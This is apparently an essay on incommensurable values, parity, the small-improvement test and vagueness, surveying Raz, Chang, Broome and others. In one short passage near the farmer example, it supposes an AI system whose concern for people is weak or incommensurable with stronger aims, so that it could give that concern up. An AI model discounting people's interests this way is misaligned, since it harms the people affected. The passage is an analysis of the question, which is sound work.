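# Incommensurable values, parity and the small-improvement argument

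## What it means for two options to be incommensurable

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Philosophers disagree about whether any options are incommensurable, and about what a sensible person does when faced with two that are. The stock example comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, which might only mean that they are equally good. If they were, any small improvement to one ought to make it better than the other. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents the case, a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

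This never happens with lengths, weights or ages. If neither of two planks is longer than the other, they are the same length. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), point out that for such properties "more", "less" and "equally" exhaust the possibilities. With the two careers, "neither is better" does not appear to imply "they are equally good".

### Better, worse, equal, and none of these

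The relation "at least as good as", written ≽, is enough to define the others. For any options A and B, we can ask whether A ≽ B and whether B ≽ A, which gives four possible pairs of answers.

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A is better than B (A ≻ B) |
| No | Yes | A is worse than B (B ≻ A) |
| Yes | Yes | A and B are equally good (A ∼ B) |
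| No | No | A and B are incommensurable |

Two axioms recur throughout the subject. Completeness means that every pair of options is ranked, with ties allowed, so for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. This rules out the bottom row of the table. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone can reject Completeness but keep Transitivity, and the usual argument for incommensurability relies on Transitivity.

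Equal goodness is also transitive, but incommensurability is not. The clarinet may be incommensurable with the law, and the law with a slightly better career on the clarinet, yet the better clarinet career is plainly better than the ordinary one. A single score therefore cannot capture such cases. If every option gets a number, with higher numbers for better options, any two options will be ranked or tied, because any two numbers are. Scoring options this way assumes Completeness. Some philosophers accept that assumption because they think it is a fact of logic that, for any comparative ("taller", "better"), one of any two things has at least as much of the quality as the other. If they are right, Raz's example must have some other explanation, such as ignorance of how the careers compare.

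Value also differs from preference, because betterness is a relation between options, while a preference is an attitude of the person choosing. The same symbols are used for both, so A ≽ B can also mean that an agent likes A at least as much as B. An agent who violates Completeness in this sense has a preferential gap. They neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them, because some small improvements leave them just as undecided. A gap in preference can occur without a gap in value, and vice versa. A musician may firmly prefer the clarinet and still think, correctly, that the law would have been no worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an account by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that connects value and preference, on which X is better than Y if and only if rationality requires a preference for X. Where neither option is better, rationality requires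 a preference for neither, so the musician's preference for the clarinet is rationally permissible.

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) argues that one option can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. She argues that "better, full stop" makes no more sense than calling one stick "greater, full stop" than another without specifying length or mass. Two careers may be incommensurable as sources of purpose but easy to rank for financial security. Some considerations do not apply to the options at all. The number four and the colour blue have no taste, so a comparison of their tastiness can neither succeed nor fail, and Chang calls such pairs noncomparable.

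People can easily swap one covering consideration for another without noticing. In the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, Chang imagines choosing an evening's entertainment between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses. Pleasure is what matters, but the chooser cannot tell which would please more and decides by novelty instead. The decision may be sensible, but it does not show how the two options compare in pleasure.

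Others, including Raz and the philosopher James Griffin, think that one value can outrank another in the abstract, without any more specific respect in which the two are compared. On this view, human life surely outranks the pleasure of a good meal. Chang replies with the example of an emergency-room doctor who could usefully save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on fine dinners. The doctor is not making a mistake about value, because what matters in living a life is a balance of several goods. This is a good reply, and it means that anyone who calls two options incommensurable "overall" has to say what "overall" includes.

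### Two words with several meanings

Chang calls a value relation positive if it describes how two things relate, as "kinder than" and "as cruel as" do, and not merely how they don't, as "not better than" does. Two options are incomparable, in Chang's terms, when no positive relation holds between them with respect to the covering consideration. Almost everyone had assumed that there are only three such relations, so that if two options are comparable, one is better, the other is better, or they are equally good. Chang named this assumption the trichotomy thesis. If it is true, Raz's careers are incomparable. Chang rejects it and proposes a fourth positive relation, parity, which would make the careers incommensurable but still comparable.

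Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" inconsistently. Raz used both to mean that neither option is better and the two are not equal. Chang reserves "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit of measurement, which is closer to the word's origin in Greek mathematics. This is a much weaker claim than Raz's, since options without a common unit may still have a clear ranking. The 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) encouraged Chang's usage, but the revision by Andersson and Hsieh (2025) adopted the sense "neither better nor equally good", which Rabinowicz also uses in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. Andersson and Herlitz also apply the word to comparisons in which it is merely vague which option is better.

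The rest of this report follows the 2025 usage. Two options are "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good. They are "incomparable" when no positive value relation holds between them, which is one possible form of incommensurability. These definitions leave open whether the trichotomy thesis is true.

### What incommensurability is not

Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) listed five kinds of incommensurability, which Andersson and Herlitz summarise as incomparability, trumping, weighting, discontinuity and pluralism. Only incomparability, as Griffin defined it, is the relation in Raz's example. The other four are all compatible with a complete ranking, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the five kinds.

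Two options can be incommensurable in the sense that no cardinal scale measures them both. A cardinal scale measures how much more of something one item has than another. The Fahrenheit scale gives differences (boiling water is 180 degrees hotter than ice) but not ratios, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, while a yardstick gives both. Items can sometimes be ranked without such a scale. The Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal (the ratio is 1 to √2), yet the diagonal is longer. In an example from Chang's *Hard Choices*, no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, but the achievement contributes more. The lack of a unit is a problem for cost-benefit analysis, which adds up very different goods in money, but it does not make the choice between the pie and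 the achievement hard.

Lexical priority is even further from incommensurability. Under what Griffin calls "trumping", any amount of the higher value, however small, is worth more than any amount of the lower. Knutsson gives the example of W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. The name "lexical" comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its place only if the first letters agree. Suppose option X contains amounts a₁ of the higher value and b₁ of the lower, and Y contains a₂ and b₂. Then X ≽ Y exactly when a₁ > a₂, or a₁ = a₂ and b₁ ≥ b₂. This rule ranks every pair of options, so it satisfies Completeness. Griffin's "discontinuity" is a milder version, in which only a sufficient amount of the higher value outranks any amount of the lower. In Chang's illustration, trumping would rank the use of a little finger above any quantity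 of chocolate, whereas discontinuity might set the threshold at the use of a big toe and let enough chocolate outrank anything less.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether two goods are incommensurable or one takes priority over the other, as a dispute between Raz and Chang shows. Raz imagined someone offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, but Raz denied that this shows companionship trumps money. If it did, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, whereas Raz thought that person had only chosen a life without companionship of that kind. For Raz the two goods are incommensurable, and believing so is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. Chang objects that incomparability is symmetrical, yet people who would never sell a friendship would gladly give money to gain one. Chang classes the case as discontinuity, or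 "emphatic comparability". The asymmetry counts against Raz's view, but it doesn't refute the claim that a person who accepts the offer need not be irrational.

The last confusion is between incommensurability and the mere plurality of values. Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern use of "incommensurable" in ethics to the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin and his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin held that there are many genuine values and that they conflict, as liberty does with equality, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness. He thought they had no common measure and that no rule always put one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin distinguishes two readings of this view. On the moderate reading, there is no master scale, but people can still judge between values case by case. On the radical reading, values cannot be compared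 at all. Everything Berlin wrote from the 1930s onwards fits the moderate reading, though some of the more dramatic passages suggest the radical one.

On the moderate reading, pluralism does not entail incommensurability. A judge may care about both justice and mercy and still find that an old, dying prisoner plainly ought to be released. Incommensurability also may not require more than one value. Chang cites the philosopher Michael Stocker's argument that pleasure alone has irreducibly different aspects, such as the sudden thrill of good news and the slow relaxation of an afternoon on the beach. If neither aspect outranks the other and they are not equal, incommensurability can arise within a single value.

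A sense of loss is also poor evidence of incommensurability. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, even though they clearly prefer the vanilla.

### Three ways to hold a value

A person who cares about two things can relate them in different ways. A farmer, for example, might care about both income and an orchard of a hundred old trees.

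The farmer might score each option by its income in pounds plus 50 for every tree left standing. Under this rule, an offer of £60 a tree is enough for the farmer to give up the whole orchard. A weight higher than 50 would raise the price required, but for any finite weight, some price would be high enough.

A farmer who gives the trees lexical priority over income refuses every offer, and would accept ruin to save one tree. If income has priority instead, the trees matter only when options bring in exactly the same money, which hardly ever happens.

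If the trees are incommensurable with income, selling them for £60 each is neither better nor worse than keeping them. The two options are not equally good either, because raising the offer to £61 would then make selling better, and it does not. No price makes selling and keeping exactly equal in value. There may still be limits, and an offer of a million pounds a tree might well make selling better. Within those limits, the farmer may sell for £60 without choosing a worse option.

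The same difference would matter for an AI system that cared a little about people but had stronger aims. If its concern for people were a small weight, a large enough gain for the other aims would outweigh it. If that concern were incommensurable with the other aims, there might be no gain large enough to outweigh it, but the system, like the farmer, could still give up what it cared about without choosing a worse option.

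The first step in judging a claim of incommensurability is the small-improvement test, which is to make one option slightly better and see whether that settles the comparison. If it does not, the cause could still be ignorance about the options or vagueness in the word "better". It makes sense to ask whether the options are on a par or incomparable only when neither explains the result. The next questions are how to represent preferences with gaps without contradiction, and whether people and AI systems actually have such preferences. Acting on these preferences is simplest when there is only one choice to make. In a sequence of choices, a series of swaps that each look harmless can leave the chooser worse off, and uncertainty about outcomes adds further difficulties. These problems have to be worked through before we can say whether an agent would do better to fill its gaps, and whether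 an AI's care for people could last in the form of preferences with gaps.

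## Running the small-improvement test

To run the small-improvement test on a pair of careers like Raz's, suppose a graduate can become a solicitor on £80,000 a year (A) or an orchestral clarinettist on £40,000 (B), and wants to know which would be the better career overall. After much thought, the graduate judges that neither is. Let A+ be the same legal job on £81,000. The argument is then:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
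2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either, which makes them incommensurable.

The conclusion depends on the rule that if A+ is better than A, and A is exactly as good as B, then A+ is better than B. Suppose the two careers are equally good. The legal job on £81,000 is better than the one on £80,000, so by the rule it is also better than the clarinet career. The graduate has judged that it is not, so the careers cannot be equally good.

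The rule follows from Transitivity. If A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B, then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ were also true, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. Hence A+ ≻ B. Decision theorists call this rule PI-transitivity because it combines a strict preference (P) with an indifference (I).

A sceptic may not trust anyone's judgement about one particular pay rise. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a version of the argument that does not rely on such a judgement. It starts with a legal salary so low that law is plainly worse than the clarinet, and raises it a dollar at a time until law is plainly better. Chang finds it plausible that a single dollar cannot turn a career from worse than a very different one into better. If so, at some salary along the way law is neither better nor worse than the clarinet. On the same premise, the two cannot be equally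 good at that salary, because fifty cents less would then make law worse and fifty cents more would make it better, a difference of only a dollar. The steps resemble the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, so the result may come from vagueness in the word "better".

### Where the argument came from

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) wanted to distinguish people who prefer the option they choose from people who would have been as happy with the other. He suggested adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one option. An indifferent person should then choose whichever option has the bonus. Savage admitted that this was partly circular, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. He also considered leaving some pairs of options unranked, but guessed that this "would prove a blind alley".

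According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce presented a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa took it up in 1974, in a passage that Raleigh quotes in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. De Sousa described a woman who could not choose between her virtue and $1,000. She was just as undecided when the sum was $1,500, though she preferred $1,500 to $1,000. Either her indifference was intransitive or the options were incomparable, and de Sousa preferred to call them incomparable.

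These early versions were about preferences. In 1984 Derek Parfit applied the same reasoning to value, using the example of two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. A judge might rank neither the novelist nor the first poet above the other. The second poet has a slight edge over the first, yet need not beat the novelist. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the argument to conflicting moral requirements, and Raz applied it to careers. Chang later named it the small-improvement argument.

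### How to run the test

The chooser first has to fix the covering consideration, because it is easy to change it halfway through. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected to Chang that extra salary might make the legal job better *as a legal career* without making it better as a career. "Better" would then mean one thing when we compare A+ with A and another when we compare A+ with B. Chang replies that we can use the narrower consideration throughout. If neither a job in public interest law nor one in corporate law is the better legal career, a slightly higher salary for the public interest lawyer still need not make that job the better legal career.

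The next step is to choose a sweetening large enough to make A+ clearly better than A, but small compared with the differences between A and B. It need not be money; Messerli and Reuter add two extra holidays to the lawyer's job. A practical approach is to start small and increase the change until it matters. The graduate learns much more by finding that law becomes better than the clarinet only above £120,000, and worse only below £60,000, than by finding that £1,000 makes no difference.

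The chooser should then sweeten and sour both options. If A and B were equally good, all four changes would settle the comparison.

| Comparison | Result if A and B are equally good |
|---|---|
| A+ with B | A+ is better |
| A− with B | B is better |
| B+ with A | B+ is better |
| B− with A | A is better |

Given Transitivity, one failure rules out a tie. All four comparisons are still worth making, because a single one can miss a gap. Suppose the legal job pays exactly £120,000, the most it can pay without being better than the clarinet. Adding £1,000 makes law better, just as it would if the careers were tied. But subtracting £1,000 does not make the clarinet better, which reveals the gap. If all four changes settle the comparison, the options may be equally good, or the gap may be narrower than the changes.

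It is best to compare the options in pairs rather than present A, A− and B together. Experimenters have often found that adding a slightly worse version of one option to a menu makes people more likely to choose the original. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) connects this "decoy effect" with the souring version of the test. The chooser also has to be free to answer "neither", since a person who is forced to choose will pick an option whether or not they prefer it.

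### When the test misleads

A chooser may fail to prefer A+ to B because the difference is too small to notice. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) argued that people cannot discriminate perfectly between levels of utility, so their indifference need not be transitive. His example is someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups run from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube, the drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

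A drinker can fail the small-improvement test without any incommensurability. Suppose the drinker always likes less sugar better but only notices differences of half a cube or more. Cup A has 2.3 cubes, cup B has 2.0, and A+ has 1.7. The drinker can't tell A from B, so has no preference between them. The drinker prefers A+ to A, because it has 0.6 cubes less, but not to B, because it has only 0.3 less. These preferences match the argument's premises, even though the cups differ only in sweetness and less is always better.

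Adding a dollar to one of two trips leaves a similar doubt. A traveller who cannot decide between Austin and Boston may still be undecided when the Austin trip comes with a dollar, even though they would rather go to Austin with the dollar than without it. But even if the trips are equally good without the dollar, the traveller's comparison of the two cities may be too imprecise to detect the difference a dollar makes.

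A larger bonus helps, though not always. In a blog post, Pruss (2014) describes Curly, who is undecided between staying honest and taking a $1,000,000 bribe, and remains undecided when the bribe rises to $1,010,000. Curly is not indifferent between the two bribes, so honesty seemingly cannot be exactly as good as both. Brian Cutter replied in the comments that each bribe may be *indiscriminable* from honesty, in its value to Curly, without being equal to it. If Curly always prefers more money, at most one sum is exactly as good as honesty, and he may be unable to tell which. The extra $10,000 is easy to notice when comparing the two bribes, but perhaps not when comparing a bribe with honesty.

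Chang points out that in hard cases the options differ in obvious ways, unlike two cups of coffee that taste the same. This answers the objection from the coffee example but not the one from Curly, who can see how a bribe differs from honesty and still not know how they compare in value. The test alone cannot rule out that kind of ignorance.

The test can also go wrong if A+ is not better than A. The tester usually improves one feature and assumes that the whole has improved. Chang doubts this always follows, because the value of a whole may depend on how its parts fit together (philosophers call such a whole an organic unity). More pleasure, for example, might make a life worse by unbalancing it. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz discuss another of Chang's examples, a murder-mystery epilogue that adds some literary merit to *Pride and Prejudice* but spoils the novel.

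Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto, the principle that if one thing is better than another along some dimension and at least as good along all the others, it is better overall. They suggest that balance may be a dimension too. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, while another scores 100 and 50. The second seems to be a pure improvement. But if balance is scored as minus twice the difference between pleasure and meaning, the full scores are (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100). The second life is then worse in one respect, so it may be worse overall without violating the principle.

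Cristian Constantinescu raised a different worry, that some improvements are too small to affect the whole. Adding two mildly insightful lines to a David Lodge novel might make it more insightful but no better. Hedden and Muñoz reply that a tiny improvement is still an improvement. This seems right if the lines change nothing else, but someone running the test has to check for other changes. A higher salary, for example, may bring longer hours or resentful colleagues. It is safest to compare A+ with A directly, using the same covering consideration as in the rest of the test.

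The features left alone also have to be equally good in A and A+. Hedden and Muñoz use a three-person example to show that being no worse is not enough. Let *x* and *y* be incommensurable levels of welfare, and let *x+* be slightly better than *x* but still incommensurable with *y*.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | *y* | *x+* | *x* |
| Second person | *x* | *y* | *x+* |
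| Third person | *x+* | *x* | *y* |

Plan 1 is better than Plan 2 for the third person and not worse for anyone, because the outcomes for the other two people are incommensurable. By the same standard, Plan 2 is better than Plan 3, and Plan 3 is better than Plan 1. If being better in one way and worse in none made a plan better overall, the ranking would be circular. So a pay rise that comes with a move to an incommensurable city can't serve as the sweetening.

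### What a positive result proves

Even if all three judgements are true, they do not refute Completeness by themselves. Raleigh shows that the argument also works in reverse. If we keep the judgements but assume Completeness instead of Transitivity, A and B must be equally good, since neither is better. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so PI-transitivity is false, and therefore so is Transitivity. The judgements are inconsistent with the two axioms taken together, but the test doesn't show which axiom to give up. Some philosophers, such as Donald Regan, keep both axioms and deny that a fully rational person would make all three judgements.

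Raleigh concludes that the argument is a distraction until someone has weighed the independent reasons for each axiom, though Raleigh weakly favours keeping Transitivity. In the coffee case, the reverse argument correctly concludes that the drinker's preferences are complete and their indifference is intransitive. But that result depends on what the drinker can taste, and whether two careers are equally good does not depend on anyone's ability to tell them apart. Transitivity is therefore easier to keep for value than for preference, though a few philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, have challenged it for value too.

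Van Hees and colleagues work out how much of Transitivity the test needs for three kinds of small change: an improvement, a worsening and a neutral variant, which is a changed version of A that is exactly as good as A. They prove that, for each kind, the inference to incommensurability is valid for a given set of three options if and only if those options obey the corresponding transitivity rule.

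| Change to A | Observation | Rule needed |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, A+ | A+ is not better than B | If A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B, then A+ ≻ B |
| Worsening, A− | B is not better than A− | If B ∼ A and A ≻ A−, then B ≻ A− |
| Neutral variant, A′ | A′ is better or worse than B | If A′ ∼ A and A ∼ B, then A′ ∼ B |

In one example of a neutral variant, a music lover enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally. The music lover has no preference between the first concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but prefers the second concert to the opera. If indifference is transitive, the first concert and the opera cannot be tied.

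A weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, is enough to show incommensurability somewhere among the three options. It requires that if a chain of "at least as good as" leads from X to Y, then Y is not better than X. Suppose the clarinet were tied with the legal job at both £80,000 and £81,000. A chain would then lead from the £80,000 job through the clarinet to the £81,000 job, even though the £81,000 job is better than the £80,000 one. Suzumura consistency rules this out, so the clarinet must be incommensurable with at least one of the legal jobs, though we cannot say which. Van Hees and colleagues prove that the test reveals incommensurability somewhere among the three options exactly when they satisfy Suzumura consistency.

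They also argue that none of this need threaten rational choice. An observer can't rule out from the test that the chooser's ranking is complete, with B tied with both A and A+. In that case, A+ and B are each at least as good as everything else available, so the chooser can still pick a best option. If the ranking has a gap but is Suzumura-consistent, it contains no cycle of preferences and ties that includes a strict preference. A complete ranking that fits the test does contain such a cycle, since A+ is better than A, A is tied with B, and B is tied with A+. They conclude, with mild surprise, that the test may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the ranking is complete.

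The existence of a permissible choice does not settle how the graduate should decide between law and the clarinet. Suzumura consistency also does not prevent every losing series of swaps. If the clarinet is incommensurable with both legal jobs, a solicitor on £81,000 could leave for the orchestra and later return to the law on £80,000, without ever accepting a career worse than the one they were giving up.

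## Ruling out ignorance and vagueness

Even if the graduate answers every question in the small-improvement test sincerely, the two careers may not be incommensurable. The graduate may not know how they compare, or "better" may be too vague for there to be a definite answer about whether one career is better than the other.

### Ignorance

Chang calls people "epistemicists" if they think that in every hard comparison one option is better or the two are equal, even if nobody can find out which. Regan is one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2022 paper by Forrester for the idea that limits on what we can learn make comparable options look incommensurable.

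A graduate who doesn't know how often orchestras tour, or how many young solicitors quit, can easily find out and should then run the test again. Epistemicism concerns the ignorance that remains when the graduate knows the facts about both careers but not how their merits add up. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that ignorance explains such cases, because asking friends or experts would not tell us whether music is a higher art than sculpture. This objection isn't decisive, since there may be truths that no one can know.

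Chang replies with a comparison in which the chooser seems to know everything relevant. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and the only question is which tastes better to them. They judge that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first but not better than the coffee. This is a stronger case than Curly's bribe, where Curly might not know how valuable honesty is. But it assumes that people can always tell how much they are enjoying something, and Luce's cups of sweetened coffee suggest that they can't when the differences are small.

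In a chapter for Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang adds that epistemicism requires an implausible precision. For any two careers, there would have to be a truth, which we are not smart enough to discover, about whether one more dollar of salary makes the first better. Some philosophers already accept hidden truths of this kind, because they think every vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot locate. On their view, there is a point at which losing a single hair makes a man bald. According to Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, Flanigan and Halstead argued in 2018 that if this view of vagueness is right, options must be comparable. Chang's objection should trouble people who reject this view, but those who accept an unknowable boundary for "bald" have little reason to reject one for "better career".

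We can also ask whether the graduate treats the question as having a hidden answer. Suppose law would tie with the clarinet at some salary between £60,000 and £120,000, and the graduate thinks every salary in that range is equally likely. The chance that law on £80,000 is the better career is then (80 − 60)/(120 − 60), or one in three. The clarinet is the better bet, and a rise to £81,000 slightly improves the odds for law. At £90,000 the odds are even, so any rise should lead the graduate to prefer law. If no small rise within the range would lead them to prefer it, they are not treating the comparison as a matter of unknown fact, though they may be wrong not to.

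### Vagueness

Some people are borderline cases of baldness, meaning that it is indeterminate whether they are bald. Counting their hairs doesn't help, because "bald" has no exact cutoff. "Better" may have borderline cases too. If so, one of the three standard relations holds between law and the clarinet, but it is indeterminate which.

A common way to model vagueness, due to the philosopher Kit Fine, is supervaluation. A vague word has many admissible precise meanings, or sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if true on every sharpening, definitely false if false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. In the graduate's case, each sharpening of "better career" might fix a different salary at which law ties with the clarinet.

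| Salary at which law ties with the clarinet | Law on £80,000, compared with the clarinet | Law on £81,000, compared with the clarinet |
|---|---|---|
| £70,000 | Better | Better |
| £80,000 | Equally good | Better |
| £100,000 | Worse | Worse |

Law on £81,000 is better than law on £80,000 on every sharpening, but it is indeterminate whether law at either salary is better than the clarinet. A graduate could easily report this as "law is still not better", the answer that seems to show incommensurability. Yet no sharpening makes all the test's premises true together. If law on £80,000 is neither better nor worse than the clarinet on a given sharpening, the two are exactly tied, so law on £81,000 is better than the clarinet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ryan Wasserman, Justin Klocksiem and Johan Gustafsson among the philosophers who conclude that the test cannot rule out vagueness.

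Dorr and colleagues try to explain why it sounds right to say that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good. They compare this with the remark that George Costanza, from the sitcom *Seinfeld*, is not bald but also not *not* bald. Taken literally, the remark is a contradiction, but we understand it to mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. They suggest that we should hear claims of incommensurability in the same way, and point out that philosophers who make such claims tend to hedge. Parfit, for instance, wrote that there were "no precise truths" about which of two very different pains was worse. The hedging is weak evidence for this reading, because careful writers also hedge when they propose something unfamiliar.

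They also suspect that the test proves too much. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be silly to object that teaching one more class would have made one CV better. In ordinary talk, "equally good" often covers a range. The graduate may likewise compare the careers roughly at first, then switch to a finer standard when the two legal salaries come up. This would explain the result when the sweetening is tiny, but it is less convincing when a rise of £20,000 makes no difference either.

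The vagueness view is simpler because everyone already agrees that value words are vague. If vagueness explains the graduate's answers, we don't need to add incommensurability. But vagueness and incommensurability can coexist. Raz believed in both, and the range from £60,000 to £120,000 might contain an incommensurable middle with vague edges.

### Broome's collapsing principle

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that vagueness and incommensurability could not coexist in this way. His restatement, in a 2022 chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, uses the case of a student whom Jean-Paul Sartre described. In occupied France, the student had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving for Britain to join the Free French. The argument runs as follows:

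1. Hold the option of staying fixed, and line up versions of leaving in small steps, from a very dangerous journey with little chance of success to an easy one.
2. At the top of the row, leaving is definitely better than staying. At the bottom, it is definitely worse.
3. Suppose that in the middle there is a zone where leaving and staying are incommensurable.
4. "Better" is vague, so the zone has no sharp upper edge. Near that edge are versions of leaving for which staying is definitely not better, but it is indeterminate whether leaving is.
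5. The collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.
6. So near the edge, leaving is definitely better than staying. But these were supposed to be borderline cases. The same contradiction arises at the lower edge, so there is no incommensurable zone.

Vagueness alone does not lead to the contradiction. The principle applies only when one option is definitely not better than the other. If it is indeterminate whether leaving is better and indeterminate whether staying is better, neither option meets that condition.

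The principle is attractive because we can deny that X is better but can't deny that Y is, which gives Y an advantage. But it has counterexamples. Erik Carlson imagined two alarm clocks that differ only in that one is waterproof. The ordinary clock is definitely not better, but it may be indeterminate whether the waterproof one is, if it is indeterminate whether being waterproof makes an alarm clock any better. Broome objected that it cannot be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to a thing's value. Gustafsson avoids this objection with an example of two cavaliers who are alike except that one has a full head of hair and the other is borderline bald. Baldness definitely counts against a cavalier, so it is indeterminate whether the one with the full head of hair is better, though he is definitely not worse.

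Luke Elson gives the example that Broome finds convincing. When planning a holiday, Elson prefers large countries to others, and does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better. But France is better only if it is large, so France would have to be definitely large. The same reasoning, applied to France and China, implies that France is definitely not large.

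The problem also arises for weight, so it does not depend on Elson's preference, which Broome calls highly contrived. In an example from Dorr and colleagues, a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown on to a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and the statue is definitely not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together. Applying the principle twice implies that the statue's weight lies strictly between the weight of the original bronze and that of the bronze and crown together. Only part of the crown would then belong to the statue, which is absurd.

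In all these cases the two things might turn out to be equal, which the principle doesn't allow for. Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, therefore considered the weaker conclusion that Y is definitely either better than X or equally good. This is true of France and Ireland, and it still rules out the incommensurable zone, because near the zone's upper edge leaving would definitely be at least as good as staying. Broome sees no independent reason to accept the repaired principle, and he seems right. Someone who believes in the zone will say that near its edge, leaving is either better than staying or incommensurable with it, and the repaired principle rules this out without an argument.

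Broome now treats the original principle as some evidence against incommensurability, since it may still hold in common cases. He adds that leaving seems to improve relative to staying as the journey gets safer, all the way up the row. Vagueness explains this, because leaving is better on more and more sharpenings. But inside an incommensurable zone, every version of leaving has the same standing, since none is better than staying, worse or equally good. Broome admits that something else could explain the gradation, and an obvious candidate is the size of the improvement still needed. If law becomes better than the clarinet only above £120,000, a law job paying £110,000 is closer to that point than one paying £80,000, because it needs a smaller rise.

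Chang doubts that we can always construct such a row, since a small change may introduce a new consideration or upset the balance of the whole. Chang's own argument for parity relies on a similar row but needs only one that works, whereas Broome's argument has to work in every claimed case of incommensurability.

### Are hard choices borderline cases?

Chang argued in a 2002 paper that borderline cases feel different from hard choices. People are as willing to call a borderline bald man bald as to call him not bald. In a hard choice between law and the clarinet, they are willing to say that law is not better but not willing to say that it is. This may be true of some people, but a graduate who leans towards law one day and the clarinet the next seems more like someone facing a borderline case.

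Chang's 2022 chapter further develops a second argument, which concerns arbitrary rulings. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can rule that he is, and no question remains, but ruling that investment banking is a better career than interior design does not settle how the two compare. Chang calls what is left unsettled "resolutional remainder".

Defenders of the vagueness view have suggested that people remain uneasy after an arbitrary ruling because the stakes are high, or because others might reasonably have ruled differently. Chang replies that the remainder, the question such a ruling leaves unresolved, has nothing to do with unease. A primary school teacher may have to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer, but arbitrarily ruling for Timmy's painting over Tommy's would still not settle which is more beautiful.

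Dorr and colleagues answer with a predicate that is plainly vague, "good career". Suppose a row of careers alternates between two professions and improves from bad to good, but neither of any two neighbours seems better than the other. Most people would deny that one neighbour is good while the next is not. If they were right about every pair, no career in the row could be good unless all of them were, which is absurd. This is the puzzle of the heap, so vagueness must be responsible. But picking a career at random and declaring it the first good one would not settle anything either. If an arbitrary ruling leaves a remainder here, then a remainder does not prove that a case isn't vague.

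Chang might reply that such a ruling settles the matter. The 2022 chapter accepts that "good life" may be vague, and that where we draw the line is then arbitrary. That seems hard to believe when something depends on the line, such as whether a child's prospects are good enough for the child to stay where they are. Chang's argument distinguishes hard choices from the vagueness of "bald", but not from the vagueness of evaluative terms such as "good life".

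### The argument from ordinary comparatives

Dorr and colleagues defend the vagueness view and also argue that the logic of words such as "better", "healthier" and "funnier" guarantees Completeness. Their only condition is that each thing being compared is at least as good, healthy or funny as itself. This excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as those involving the height of the square root of two.

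The first argument against incommensurability is that certain inferences seem valid, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." If the papers were incommensurable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Inferences of this form fail for relations that obviously hold in neither direction between some pairs of things. For example, if my carburettor is not part of your computer, it doesn't follow that your computer is part of my carburettor.

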